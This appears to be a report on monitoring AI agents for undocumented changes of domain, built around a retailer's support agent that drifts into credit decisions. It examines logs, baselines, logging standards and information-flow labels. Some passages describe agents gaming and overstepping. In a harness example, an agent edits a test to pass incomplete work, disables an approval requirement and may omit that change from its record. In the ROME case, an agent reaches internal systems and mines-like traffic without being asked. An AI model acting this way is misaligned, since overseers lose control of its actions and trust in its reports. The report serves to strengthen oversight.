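The envelope contains every trace that the specification permits, and nobody has to list them. The specification can set which tools and data each agent may use, how much it may decide alone, when a person must approve an action, whether it may create other agents, and how much time or money it may spend. In one example, a group of research agents may spend at most $1 and 180 seconds on a run, and needs approval before writing a note. The example doesn't prescribe the order in which the agents search and read.

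The meaning of "documented" changes with the method. Under a list, a run is documented if its sequence matches an entry. Under bounds, it is documented if it breaks none of them, even if nobody ever imagined that particular run. Suppose the retailer replaced its list with two bounds:

- Every run starts with `verify_identity`.
- No run uses both `read_payment_history` and `offer_payment_plan`.

The agent's six tools allow 9,330 sequences of one to five calls, and 1,221 of them satisfy both bounds. As the retailer wants, the double read now counts as documented and the payment-plan run does not. But the 1,221 also include a run that verifies the customer's identity and then issues four refunds. A list of documented sequences would have flagged that run, but the bounds allow it because their author considered credit and forgot about refunds.

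Lists therefore tend to produce too many alarms, and bounds too few. Only bounds are practical for an agent with more than a handful of tools, but the retailer should test them on unusual runs as well as ordinary ones. It also needs evidence that it has assessed the whole class of behaviour the bounds allow, since otherwise behaviour would count as documented merely because nobody thought to forbid it.

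Some bounds are hard to check even though they are easy to write. The retailer could state that the agent must not judge anyone's ability to pay, which would put the misused fraud check outside the envelope, but software that sees only tool names couldn't detect the violation. Luo and Leon-Garcia claim enforcement only for constraints that the software can evaluate reliably, and only when every relevant action passes through the checking layer. They built a prototype and ran three example specifications 50 times each, with a script approving every request for human review. These runs show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how well a set of bounds separates good runs from bad ones.

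### A baseline learned from past runs

A company can avoid writing most of this description by having software learn it from the agent's history. *TraceAegis* (2025) first builds a profile from past runs assumed to be normal, then checks whether each new run conforms to it. One of its examples is an agent that directs patients to medical departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may go to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. The software therefore looks for short groups of tool calls that stay stable from run to run, and for the usual hierarchy among the tools, without requiring one complete sequence.

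Such a profile can allow for ordinary variation without anyone listing it. If the agent often reads an order twice, the double read soon counts as normal. The profile can also flag a combination that nobody thought to forbid, such as four refunds in a row, if that sequence does not appear in the history.

The main weakness is the assumption that the history was normal. Suppose the agent had been assessing customers' ability to pay since its first week, and the retailer built the profile from three months of logs. The five calls in the payment-plan run would be part of the profile, and the detector would accept them. If the retailer later told the agent to pass these customers to an employee, the corrected runs would look unusual instead.

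*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes anomaly detection as finding departures from "normal or expected" behaviour. Behaviour can be normal, in the sense of frequent, without being expected. For example, this agent may often run credit assessments that the retailer neither expected nor approved. According to the survey, some behaviour is also anomalous only relative to the intent of the task, a specification or safety requirements. A profile built from frequencies contains none of these.

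The retailer could check the history before learning from it, but it would need a written baseline to do that. It could instead learn from test runs from before release, which staff can inspect more closely, but those runs cover only the situations that the testers thought of, so real customers would set off many false alarms. It would be more sensible to use the learned baseline to pick out runs worth reading and the written one to judge them, because a learned baseline alone would treat anything that had happened before as documented.

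### Saving the agent's state by date

Suppose the agent made no payment offers in April and twelve in June. In between, the retailer reworded the prompt, the model's developer released an update, the agent saved several notes about late payers to its memory, and a manager relaxed a rule about discounts. Any of these changes, or chance, could explain the offers. If the retailer has only the current versions of the prompt, model, memory and rules, it can't find out which.

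The retailer could find the cause of the offers using the dated snapshots of tools, memory and rules that Nannini and colleagues recommend. It can restore the April version of one component at a time, give the agent the same customer message again, and repeat each test often enough to allow for random variation. If the offers disappear when it restores the April memory, the agent's notes are the likely cause. Kaptein and colleagues would also record the version of the rules in force at every step of a run, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision to allow or block an action.

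Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, make a similar case for everything that surrounds the model, including its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. They call this the harness. It can matter a great deal: they cite a test of 50 mobile software tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. A single snapshot at release soon becomes stale if somebody can change the tools or permissions separately, so they propose five records:

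1. What the developer released.
2. Which parts may change, and which may not.
3. The configuration at the start of a run.
4. Any material change during the run, including who requested and authorised it.
5. The configuration and outcome at the end.

Comparing the third and fifth records is particularly useful when an agent can alter its own harness. In one example, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool write permission, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Any one of these steps may not show how much control the operator has lost, but together they weaken the checks and widen the agent's powers.

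Gertler and colleagues advise generating these records from the live configuration where possible, since a separately maintained document goes stale. But if the system writes its own record, an agent able to disable an approval could also omit that change from the record. They therefore recommend storing the record where the agent can't alter it and comparing it with independent observations of the configuration.

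Snapshots of memory also raise a data protection problem, because the memory may contain customers' personal data. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's AEPD also wants strict retention periods for agent memory and a way to erase a person's data from it. Keeping every version indefinitely would make a retailer's investigations easier but weaken its data protection position. The retailer could keep full copies for a short period and then only a record of what kind of information changed and when, although this would limit how far back it could rerun a case.

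### What developers publish

A retailer that buys an agent may want to take much of its baseline from the developer, but some of the information it needs may not be public. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 prominent agents, from the tools it can use to the approvals it requires. As of the end of 2025, they found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries.

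The gaps were much larger for safety. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on testing and risks) that covered the agent and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents, which a retailer would be likely to use, had the highest share of missing safety information, at 66%.

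These figures cover only public documents, and developers may disclose more to customers under contract. Staufer and colleagues asked developers to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The results are also a year old. The AI Agent Index website still listed the 2025 edition as the latest in June 2026, and no newer one seems to have appeared by early December.

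Better publication would solve only part of the retailer's problem. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's business platform as a joint product of HubSpot and its customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributes. HubSpot can document the functions it supplies, but it can't know that a particular retailer keeps payment histories for fraud checks and never meant to use them for credit decisions. The retailer has to write that part of the baseline itself.

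## What the records show and what they miss

To check the support agent against its baseline, the retailer needs a record of what the agent does. A run that ends in a payment plan can leave entries in four places: the agent framework (the software that runs the model and passes on its requests), a gateway between the agent and its tools, the operating system and network underneath, and the accounts system that creates the plan. These records differ so much that the same run can look like a credit assessment in one and routine work in another.

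### One run in four records

Take a customer who owes €240 and receives an offer of three monthly instalments of €80. The four records would typically contain the following:

| Recording point | Typical fields | Question it answers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Conversation, agent version, model, order of steps, sometimes the messages | Which steps led to the offer? | Anything done outside the framework |
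| Gateway | Tool name, arguments, result, time, credentials | What did the agent request and receive? | The conversation and the model's reasoning |
| Operating system and network | Programs started, files opened, addresses contacted | Did the agent do anything outside its tools? | The business meaning of the activity |
| Accounts system | Customer, amount, dates, login used | What changed for the customer? | The reason for the change |

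The framework's record is usually the best place to start because it has the whole run in order. A gateway is harder for the agent to avoid, and its entry for `send_message` includes the text the customer received because that text is one of the call's arguments. But if the agent told the invoice customer only that payment by invoice wasn't available, the message doesn't show that the agent had judged them to be short of money. The model's output between tool calls might show this, if the framework keeps it, although a model's stated reasons aren't always the ones that determined its answer.

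The operating system and network records would look much the same for a payment plan as for a refund, because in both cases the agent's server contacts the retailer's systems and sends an email. These records are more useful for activity that doesn't go through a tool.

The accounts system records a new plan however the agent created it, so the retailer can check those records against the gateway's. If the accounts system shows twelve plans under the agent's login in June but the gateway shows nine calls to `offer_payment_plan`, the agent created three plans by some other route, or somebody else was using its login.

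### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, so that one company's software can read another's records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out the format for agents. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a call to the model, a tool call or a request to another agent. In the spring 2026 version, the fields for a request to an agent fall into four groups:

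- Always required: the kind of operation and the model's provider.
- Required when available or applicable: the agent's name, identifier and version, the model, and an identifier for the conversation.
- Recommended: model settings and the amount of text that went in and out.
- Off unless somebody turns them on: the messages, including tool calls with their arguments.

Most of the data the retailer needs to detect a domain crossing is not recorded by default. Tool names are easier to obtain. According to a summary of the format's history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.41 requires the name of each tool-call span to include the tool's name. The payment-plan run would therefore still appear as five tool names in an order that no documented workflow contains, but the misused fraud check would look like an ordinary one.

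Sampling can remove even the tool names. Busy companies often keep only some of their traces to save storage, and the software may decide which to keep when a span begins. OpenTelemetry recommends supplying the operation, provider, model and server address for this decision, but none of these fields distinguishes a refund from a payment plan. A retailer that kept one run in ten at random would lose the records of about nine in ten of its payment plans.

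The format is also still changing. OpenTelemetry labels the agent conventions "Development", and Greptime's history of them lists a new name for the provider field in version 1.37 and the first conventions for the Model Context Protocol in version 1.39. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software not to switch to the new version by default, so that updates don't break their customers' systems. Two parts of one agent may therefore use different names for the same field, and a detector that searches for only one name will silently miss the records that use the other.

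### What the draft logging standards add

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) explains that Article 12 of the EU AI Act, due to apply from December 2027, gives three purposes for logs but prescribes no format or fields. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system in use.

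CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of a draft international standard on AI logging, suggests that a log entry can contain a timestamp, a source, an event type, the content and a severity level. For the payment plan, these might be 10:42:07, the support agent, a tool call, three instalments of €80, and "routine". The severity level depends on what the developer expected when setting the levels, so a reviewer who reads only the severe entries would miss this one.

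Entries can come from the system's own components, its users, outside monitoring tools or other AI systems it works with, so all four of the retailer's records could count. Under the draft, logging software must also make connections between entries traceable, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible.

The reference to intended purpose makes this kind of detection harder, because a developer who chooses what to log by thinking about the risks of refunds and fraud checks has little reason to record the details of a credit assessment. The drafters acknowledge in the introduction that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. A companion European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log and another on events that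 may indicate a substantial modification, which is closer to what the retailer needs.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment, so neither was final at that point. Article 12 also covers only high-risk systems. The retailer documented its agent for refunds and fraud checks, so the article doesn't require it to log the steps that would reveal a credit assessment.

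A record also has to be trustworthy when someone reads it, perhaps months later. The Help Net Security article points out that whoever controls the servers can usually edit ordinary application logs without leaving a trace. Its author, who is building a product for this purpose, recommends signing each entry with a key that the agent doesn't hold and linking each signature to the one before. Any later change to an entry then breaks the chain, but the chain doesn't show whether an action went unrecorded.

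### Checking before or after the action

Interception software checks a proposed action before it runs and can stop it. Log review, by software or a person, takes place after the action has run, so it can reveal a problem but not prevent it. Kaptein and colleagues describe three places to intercept: around the tools, inside the agent framework, or in front of the model. They count interception as enforcement only if no action can run without passing the check. An agent that is only told to consult a checker may skip it.

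A checker that intercepts an action has less information about it, because the result doesn't exist yet. When the agent proposes `read_payment_history`, the checker has the request and the earlier steps, but not the late payments the call will return. In the payment-plan run, the best time to intervene is when the agent proposes `offer_payment_plan`, because by then the checker can also have the payment history, the customer's message and the proposed instalments. The run that misuses the fraud check has no comparable call, so the last chance to intervene is before the agent sends the message refusing the invoice.

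Someone also has to decide whether the agent stops or carries on unchecked when the checker fails. Kaptein and colleagues say it must stop if compliance with a regulation depends on the check. The retailer's customers would then wait for their refunds whenever the checker failed. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend running a new rule without enforcing it at first, so that staff can see what it would have blocked.

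A company that buys an agent as a service can often only review logs, because the agent runs on the vendor's computers and the vendor may supply logs but no way for the customer to block an action. Kaptein and colleagues regard log review as a fallback that can't satisfy a legal duty to prevent something. The customer also depends on the vendor for what the logs contain and how soon they arrive.

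The vendor's agent still has to call the retailer's own accounts system to create a plan, so the retailer can hold that request for approval. The payment history is stored in the same system, so the check could take into account that the agent had just read it. The retailer would not have the customer's message or the model's reasoning unless the vendor passed them on.

### Actions inside a script or on a screen

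Some agents can write and run code. If the retailer gave its agent a code tool for adding up orders, the agent could write a script that opens a file of past payments, counts the late ones and returns a single number. The framework might record this as one tool call, although the script did the work of several. Kaptein and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem for rules that check one step at a time, because they cannot detect a violation inside the script unless the environment breaks the script into smaller recorded actions. Keeping the text of the script helps, but a reviewer may not be able to tell from it what the script did with a particular customer's data.

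A script can also bypass the gateway and contact other systems directly, in which case the operating system and network may hold the only independent record. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case from the training of ROME, a model for agents that write and run software. A cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker.

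The violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The developers then matched the firewall's timestamps with their system records and training traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had not been asked to take them and did not need them to complete its tasks.

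The agent's own record contained the evidence, but the developers had no reason to look for it until the firewall raised an alarm. With the firewall record alone, they would still have suspected an intruder. The incident happened during training, which may have encouraged the behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do anything similar. A firewall also helps only with unusual traffic. It would not flag the support agent's credit assessment, because reading the accounts system is part of that agent's job.

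Screen control leaves a different gap in the records. Some older programs have no interface for tools, so an agent operates them by interpreting images of the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. The framework may record only that the agent clicked at a certain position, and a gateway for tool calls records nothing. The accounts system records a new payment plan, but if the agent shares a login with the support staff, nobody can tell from that entry who created it.

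Screenshots can fill part of this gap, and CEN-CENELEC's logging draft gives them as an example of a log entry. Screenshots are harder to search than named fields and also capture everything else on the screen, including other customers' details. Giving the agent its own login is cheaper and at least separates its actions from those of employees.

### Work passed to another agent

Now suppose the retailer divides the work between two agents. The support agent talks to customers, and an accounts agent answers questions about payments. The same payment plan might come about like this:

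| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support | `verify_identity` |
| 2 | Support | `read_order` |
| 3 | Support | Asks the accounts agent whether the customer can manage €240 this month |
| 4 | Accounts | `read_payment_history` |
| 5 | Accounts | Replies that three instalments would be safer |
| 6 | Support | `offer_payment_plan` |
| 7 | Support | `send_message` |

The seven steps together are plainly a credit assessment, but neither agent's record on its own shows a violation of the rule that no run may use both `read_payment_history` and `offer_payment_plan`, because each agent made only one of those calls.

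A shared identifier solves this if every entry carries it. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, advises having the calling agent record the request and the called agent record its own steps under its own name, which makes the handoff visible. Its documentation also requires a conversation identifier on every entry, to group the entries from all the agents involved. OpenTelemetry's conventions require the identifier only when it is available, so software can follow them and still leave it out.

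The identifier can be lost in ordinary operation, for example when the accounts agent starts a new conversation with a new identifier, or when the request passes through a queue or an email that drops the field. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) also describes frameworks that build new sub-agents while they run. Nobody can list these sub-agents in an inventory beforehand, and their records are linked to the others only if the framework gives each sub-agent the identifier when creating it.

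Without an identifier, an investigator has to match entries by time and content. ROME's developers did this using timestamps and a pattern that recurred over many episodes. Matching would be harder for a single run in a busy company. If the accounts agent receives 30 requests a minute and the two agents' clocks agree only to within ten seconds, a request could match any of about ten entries. An order number in both records would identify the right entry, but the support agent may not have included one in its question.

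Even a perfect identifier doesn't show what information influenced the answer. The accounts agent returns only its conclusion, so the support agent has no record of the late payments behind it. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that an agent doing delegated work should at least return the highest sensitivity level of the data it used and any restrictions on that data, but they consider the rest of the design unsettled. A rule can use this information only if some component stores it for all the agents together.

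### A shared limit that several agents break

For *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built simulated company workflows to study failures that arise between agents. In one workflow, five agents deal in turn with the same customer: support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each can pay compensation up to its own limit, a finance agent reviews larger requests, and the total for one customer must stay under a shared cap. Each payment can pass its own check while the total exceeds the cap, as with the purchasing agent's three $90 purchases, but here the payments come from different agents. Even if the total exceeded the cap, the customer would be satisfied and the task would count as complete.

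The study defines 13 risks of this kind and builds five test workflows, which cover repeated actions, reviews, handoffs, delegation, and routing work to whichever agent claims to be suited to it. The researchers vary conditions such as incentives, authority and deadlines. They count a failure as an interaction failure only if it meets four conditions:

1. The record identifies where agents or stages of the work interacted.
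2. The interaction caused, worsened, authorised or preserved the violation.
3. The run broke a rule of the organisation in a way that mattered.
4. Specific steps in the trace connect the interaction to the violation.

If there isn't enough evidence to decide whether the rule still held, they leave the case unassessed. This is sensible for companies too, since a missing record could otherwise be mistaken for one that shows no violation.

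An AI auditor then receives the record of each run, without the source code or any label identifying the risk, and must work out what went wrong. Software checks that every step the auditor cites exists, and a separate assessment checks that those steps support the finding. Another agent changes the workflow, a reviewer agent examines the change, and the researchers rerun the workflow to see whether the failure still occurs.

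Ma and colleagues found that interaction failures recurred across the kinds of rule they studied, and that tracing a failure to the point where the agents interacted gave a basis for repairing it. The workflows are artificial, so the results don't indicate how common such failures are in real companies. The conditions for auditing were also unusually good, because all the workflows run on the same software and write traces in the same format. The retailer's auditor might first have to find out which records belong together.

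### Records across organisations

The difficulty grows when the agents belong to different companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, offer a way to sort these cases. They wrote the framework at Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, which published it in August without committing the government to any action. It has three tiers, defined by how much common governance the interacting agents are sure to have:

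- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent, as when the retailer runs both the support agent and the accounts agent.
- Federated governance: several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as when the retailer and a delivery company share a marketplace.
- Open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, as when a customer's personal shopping agent contacts the retailer.

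They mainly argue that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on the tier. Records fit this pattern well. The retailer can order its own two teams to use one conversation identifier. It needs an agreement with the delivery company that covers the identifier, how long each side keeps its logs and who may see them after an incident. It can record only its own side of any interaction with the shopping agent.

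The missing half could matter if, for example, the shopping agent mentions without being asked that its owner has €80 a month to spare. The support agent could then offer instalments based on the customer's finances without calling `read_payment_history`. The retailer's log would contain the statement if it kept messages, but it would not show where the figure came from.

The framework is a tool for analysis. Reid and colleagues present a selection of risks and controls, weighted by current evidence, rather than a complete list. The framework is most useful before deployment, when the retailer can still refuse requests from agents whose records it will never be able to obtain.

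### Full records and data minimisation

A record detailed enough to show that the fraud check was misused contains the customer's messages, their payment history and the agent's assessment of their finances. The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, which is hard to reconcile with keeping everything in case it proves useful.

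Kaptein and colleagues suggest two levels of record. The company would always keep the governance metadata, such as the steps and the checker's decisions, and make it widely available for audits. It would store the content of each step under stricter controls and open it only to investigate an incident. This works for the payment-plan run, where the tool names alone would prompt somebody to look at the content, but works badly for the misused fraud check, which would never prompt an investigation because its metadata looks normal.

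The retailer could remove names, addresses and card numbers from the content before checking it. This would make detection only slightly worse, because the retailer doesn't need to know who a customer is to tell whether the agent judged their solvency. The text still wouldn't be anonymous, because a customer who explains that they lost their job at the local hospital in March may be easy to identify.

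Another option is to have software check the full text soon after each run, store a short result such as "assessed ability to pay", and delete the text after 30 days. If a customer complained in the fourth month, the retailer would still have the result but couldn't check whether it was correct. The customer may also need the deleted text to contest the decision. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 doesn't prescribe which fields the logs must contain, so it is unclear how much of the text they must include.

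## Recognising a change of domain

The retailer has to infer which domain an agent is working in, because even a complete record doesn't include it. The evidence is the tools the agent calls, the data it uses, and the text that the agent and the customer write. Tool labels are the easiest to check and text is the hardest, but only text can show whether the agent is using a fraud check to detect fraud or to judge solvency.

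### Labels on tools

A tool label records the tool's domain and, often, how much harm the tool could do. A person or a language model assigns the label before the agent runs, usually from the tool's name, description and argument format. During a run, the detector looks up the label of each tool the agent calls and reports any domain that the documented task doesn't include. If a developer connected a `get_credit_score` tool to the support agent, the first call to it would raise an alert.

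In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) labelled 177,436 public Model Context Protocol tools, written between November 2024 and February 2026, with work tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks, too many for one prompt, so the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 first picked one of 12 broad categories, then one of about 33 clusters within that category, and then one of about 47 tasks within that cluster.

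Each tool's level of impact came from the occupation its task belongs to. In an O\*NET survey, workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money, and their answers give each occupation a score from 0 to 100. Stein treated tools for occupations scoring above 75 as high-stakes and those below 50 as low-stakes. A tool can therefore get a high score from an occupation while doing only a minor part of the job. The medical tools in the collection, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

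To check the model's categories, Stein asked 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning to categorise the tools and servers without seeing the model's choices. They matched the model on 74% of individual tools and 78% of servers. They agreed less well with one another, scoring 0.57 for tools and 0.32 for servers on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The finer labels were even less reliable, and Stein mostly used the 12 broad categories.

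Those categories are too broad for the retailer, because refunds and credit decisions both fall under "Business management, finance, and customer service operations". The scheme separates customer service from finance only at the second step, where its labels are less reliable.

The labels work better for tracking the market as a whole. Stein found that 67% of the tools were for software and other IT work and 18% for the category that includes finance and customer service. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Most of them supported medium-stakes occupations, but finance had more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since they count installations and were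 available for only about a fifth of the servers.

A tool's label describes what the tool is for, but an agent may use it for something else. Stein acknowledges that the method misses the context of use. This limitation is greatest for general-purpose tools such as web browsers, which made up about half of downloads by the end of the study period. A browser has the same label whether the agent reads a returns policy or fills in a loan application. Narrow tools have the same problem. If the retailer added the label "credit" to `read_payment_history` to catch the misused fraud check, every genuine fraud check would also raise an alarm.

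### Labels on data

The retailer could label the payment history itself and have software carry the label through every step that uses it. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies it to agents. FIDES labels messages, tool calls and results, and checks the labels before any consequential action.

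A company can base its initial labels on information it already has. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that labels each sensitive record with the person it concerns, its category and who may receive it. The system can infer some of these labels from existing access lists. When the agent summarises several records, the summary inherits all their restrictions.

The usual rule for combining labels is easy to write. If an output *z* draws on *x* and *y*, its label is the join of theirs:

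ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that meets the restrictions of both. With two levels, public and secret, anything that draws on a secret becomes secret. If a label lists the people allowed to read a document, the join is the intersection of the lists, because a reader of the combined text needs permission for every part.

The retailer could list permitted purposes in the same way:

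- Order: refunds, fraud checks.
- Payment history: accounting, fraud checks.
- Anything based on both: fraud checks.

In the payment-plan run, the agent reads both records before it proposes instalments. The proposal therefore carries the label "fraud checks", which doesn't match an offer of credit. This label shows that the payment history could have influenced the offer, which tool labels can't show. A rule could use the mismatch to stop the call.

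Labels also have to account for data that affects a decision but may not appear in the output. For example, an agent might refuse an invoice only when it finds late payments, and its refusal might not mention them. *SPA* (2026) handles such cases by giving every step inside a conditional branch or loop the label of the data that the branch or loop depends on. The refusal would then carry the payment history's label regardless of its wording.

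Even so, data labels don't reveal the misused fraud check. The history's label permits fraud checks, and the agent is running the workflow that the retailer documented as a fraud check. The agent's message gets the same label as a message from a genuine fraud check, because the label records where information came from and what it may be used for, and neither has changed.

### Why data labels spread

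In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace which inputs affect a particular output, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, which processes everything in its context together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the question as open and concludes that, for now, an output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data eventually has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

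A sensitive-data label that stays attached soon covers most of an agent's calls. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls in one conversation, and four of them, at random points, return sensitive data. On average, the first of the four comes at about the fourth call, and every call from then on carries the label, or about 17 of the 20. If the agent also keeps its memory for the next customer, the next conversation begins with the label already attached.

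Purpose labels fail in a similar way, because combining data can leave no permitted purpose. If the delivery address may be used only for deliveries and refunds, and the agent reads it alongside the payment history, the two lists of permitted purposes have none in common. The detector would report a legitimate fraud check as a violation because the agent had also read the address.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much a better arrangement of agents can slow the spread of sensitive information. The simulation used only graphs of agents and randomly generated tasks, with no language model. An agent that received sensitive information was permanently marked. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent was marked. They compared each arrangement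 with an ideal one in which agents that needed each other's results could exchange them directly.

Longer tasks widened the gap between the ordinary arrangements and the ideal. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing messages through a central coordinator marked about five percentage points more of the calls than the ideal arrangement, and passing them around a ring marked about three points more. Spreading the work over more agents and confining sensitive tools to a few of them each reduced the overall share of marked calls, but more agents can mean many more connections to monitor. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove them.

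FIDES offers two ways to limit the problem. It can store a tool's result in a variable, so that the main model handles the variable's name without reading the contents. It can also pass the contents to a second model, which has no tools and returns an answer in a fixed format. The retailer could use the second model to read a payment history and return only "signs of fraud" or "no signs of fraud". The support agent would not see the late payments, and any request for the full history would warrant an alert.

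One drawback of this approach is that once an agent inspects a hidden variable, its context takes on the variable's label and its later actions become more restricted (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). The retailer must also decide whether the short answer is safe to release, since even one word carries some information. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in their test suite that hid instructions in data. The support agent's case involves no attacker, so this result is weak evidence about credit judgements.

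*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a detector meant to determine whether information actually influenced a later action. On a test designed for this question, the paper reports that 92% of the flows the detector flagged were real and that it found 94% of the real ones. FIDES scored 51% and 54%. The two systems performed about equally on two existing security tests, so the advantage may depend heavily on the test. The flows the new detector missed mostly involved information that reappeared in different words or in a later session. Its false alarms came mainly from texts that shared a topic or from facts the model had already learned.

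Both errors could occur at the retailer. A refusal that mentions only "our current payment options" would not show that late payments influenced the decision. Conversely, if a customer says that money is tight just after a genuine fraud check, the agent's sympathetic reply would share a topic with the payment history without drawing on it.

### Requests outside the agent's scope

A classifier can compare the text of a customer's request or an agent's reply with descriptions or examples of permitted work and return a domain, often with a degree of confidence. Chatbot developers worked on a version of this problem before language models could use tools. Their task, known as out-of-scope intent detection, was to recognise requests that their systems did not support.

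Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected 22,500 short requests covering 150 supported purposes, such as transferring money, and 1,200 requests that fitted none of them. They tried three methods:

- Add "out of scope" as one more category and train the classifier on examples of it.
- Reject any request for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold.
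- Use one classifier to decide whether a request is in scope and another to identify its purpose.

The best classifier identified the purpose of at least 96% of supported requests, but no method detected more than 66% of the unsupported ones. When Larson and colleagues asked people to write out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of them were out of scope. The retailer would also have trouble collecting examples of everything its agent shouldn't do.

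Researchers still use this dataset for new methods, as in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026). However, many of its unsupported requests are far from any supported topic, such as asking a banking assistant about sports results. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) added a test closer to the retailer's problem. It withheld some banking and credit card purposes, so the classifier had to reject requests about the same subject as the ones it supported.

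Newer tests give a language model a written role and check whether it keeps to it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 agents, each with lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, on 20 open-weight models. The agents received exam questions from unrelated subjects, first stated plainly and then rewritten to look like part of their job. Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99% of the plain questions in English but only 29% of the disguised ones. For Llama-3.3 (70B), the figures were 70% and 4%. Mistral (24B) refused 76% of the disguised questions, but also 27% of the legitimate ones.

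Reminding the models of their instructions helped considerably, raising Llama-3.3's overall score by 41%. These are older models, and current ones may do better. The disguises were also deliberate, whereas a customer who is short of money has no reason to hide it. The test is still relevant because a credit question at the retailer looks like ordinary support work.

A detector for domain crossings has to read the agent's replies, and its reasoning if the retailer keeps it, because the customer's request often doesn't show the crossing. The invoice customer asked an ordinary question about payment, and the agent turned it into a credit matter by the way it answered.

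### Regulated advice without a tool call

An agent can enter another domain just by writing a reply. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it supported doctors but had no FDA authorisation, so it had to avoid specific diagnoses and treatment directions, especially in emergencies.

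The researchers then asked about preventive care and about an emergency in each of five medical fields, repeating every request five times. They compared the answers with criteria drawn from the FDA's guidance. None of the final answers about preventive care resembled the output of a medical device. In the emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's did. Adding 48 examples from the guidance to the instructions did not change these overall rates.

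Every recommendation was clinically appropriate, but the models' instructions did not allow them to give such advice. A company that monitors its agent for wrong or harmful advice would have found nothing to report. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) makes out-of-scope advice a test category for this reason. In its example, an assistant meant to explain how to configure a clinical research platform is asked for a diagnosis. Answering could breach regulatory limits even if the diagnosis is correct.

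In some preventive care conversations, Llama-3 first displayed device-like advice and then quickly replaced it with an apology. A log that records messages only in their final form would miss the advice, although the user might have read it.

The study is small, with 25 emergency answers per model for each set of instructions, and both models are now old. It also tested them on a job their developers had not intended for them. The numbers therefore don't describe current products, but they show that explicit instructions may fail to keep a model out of a regulated domain.

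More recent arguments concern products that developers do intend for health questions. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, and that the FDA should treat the product as a medical device. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) explains that the decisive question in the European Union is also whether a product has an intended medical purpose. A text classifier can show that an agent gave a diagnosis, but it can't establish on its own what the company intended.

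### Classifying real agent activity

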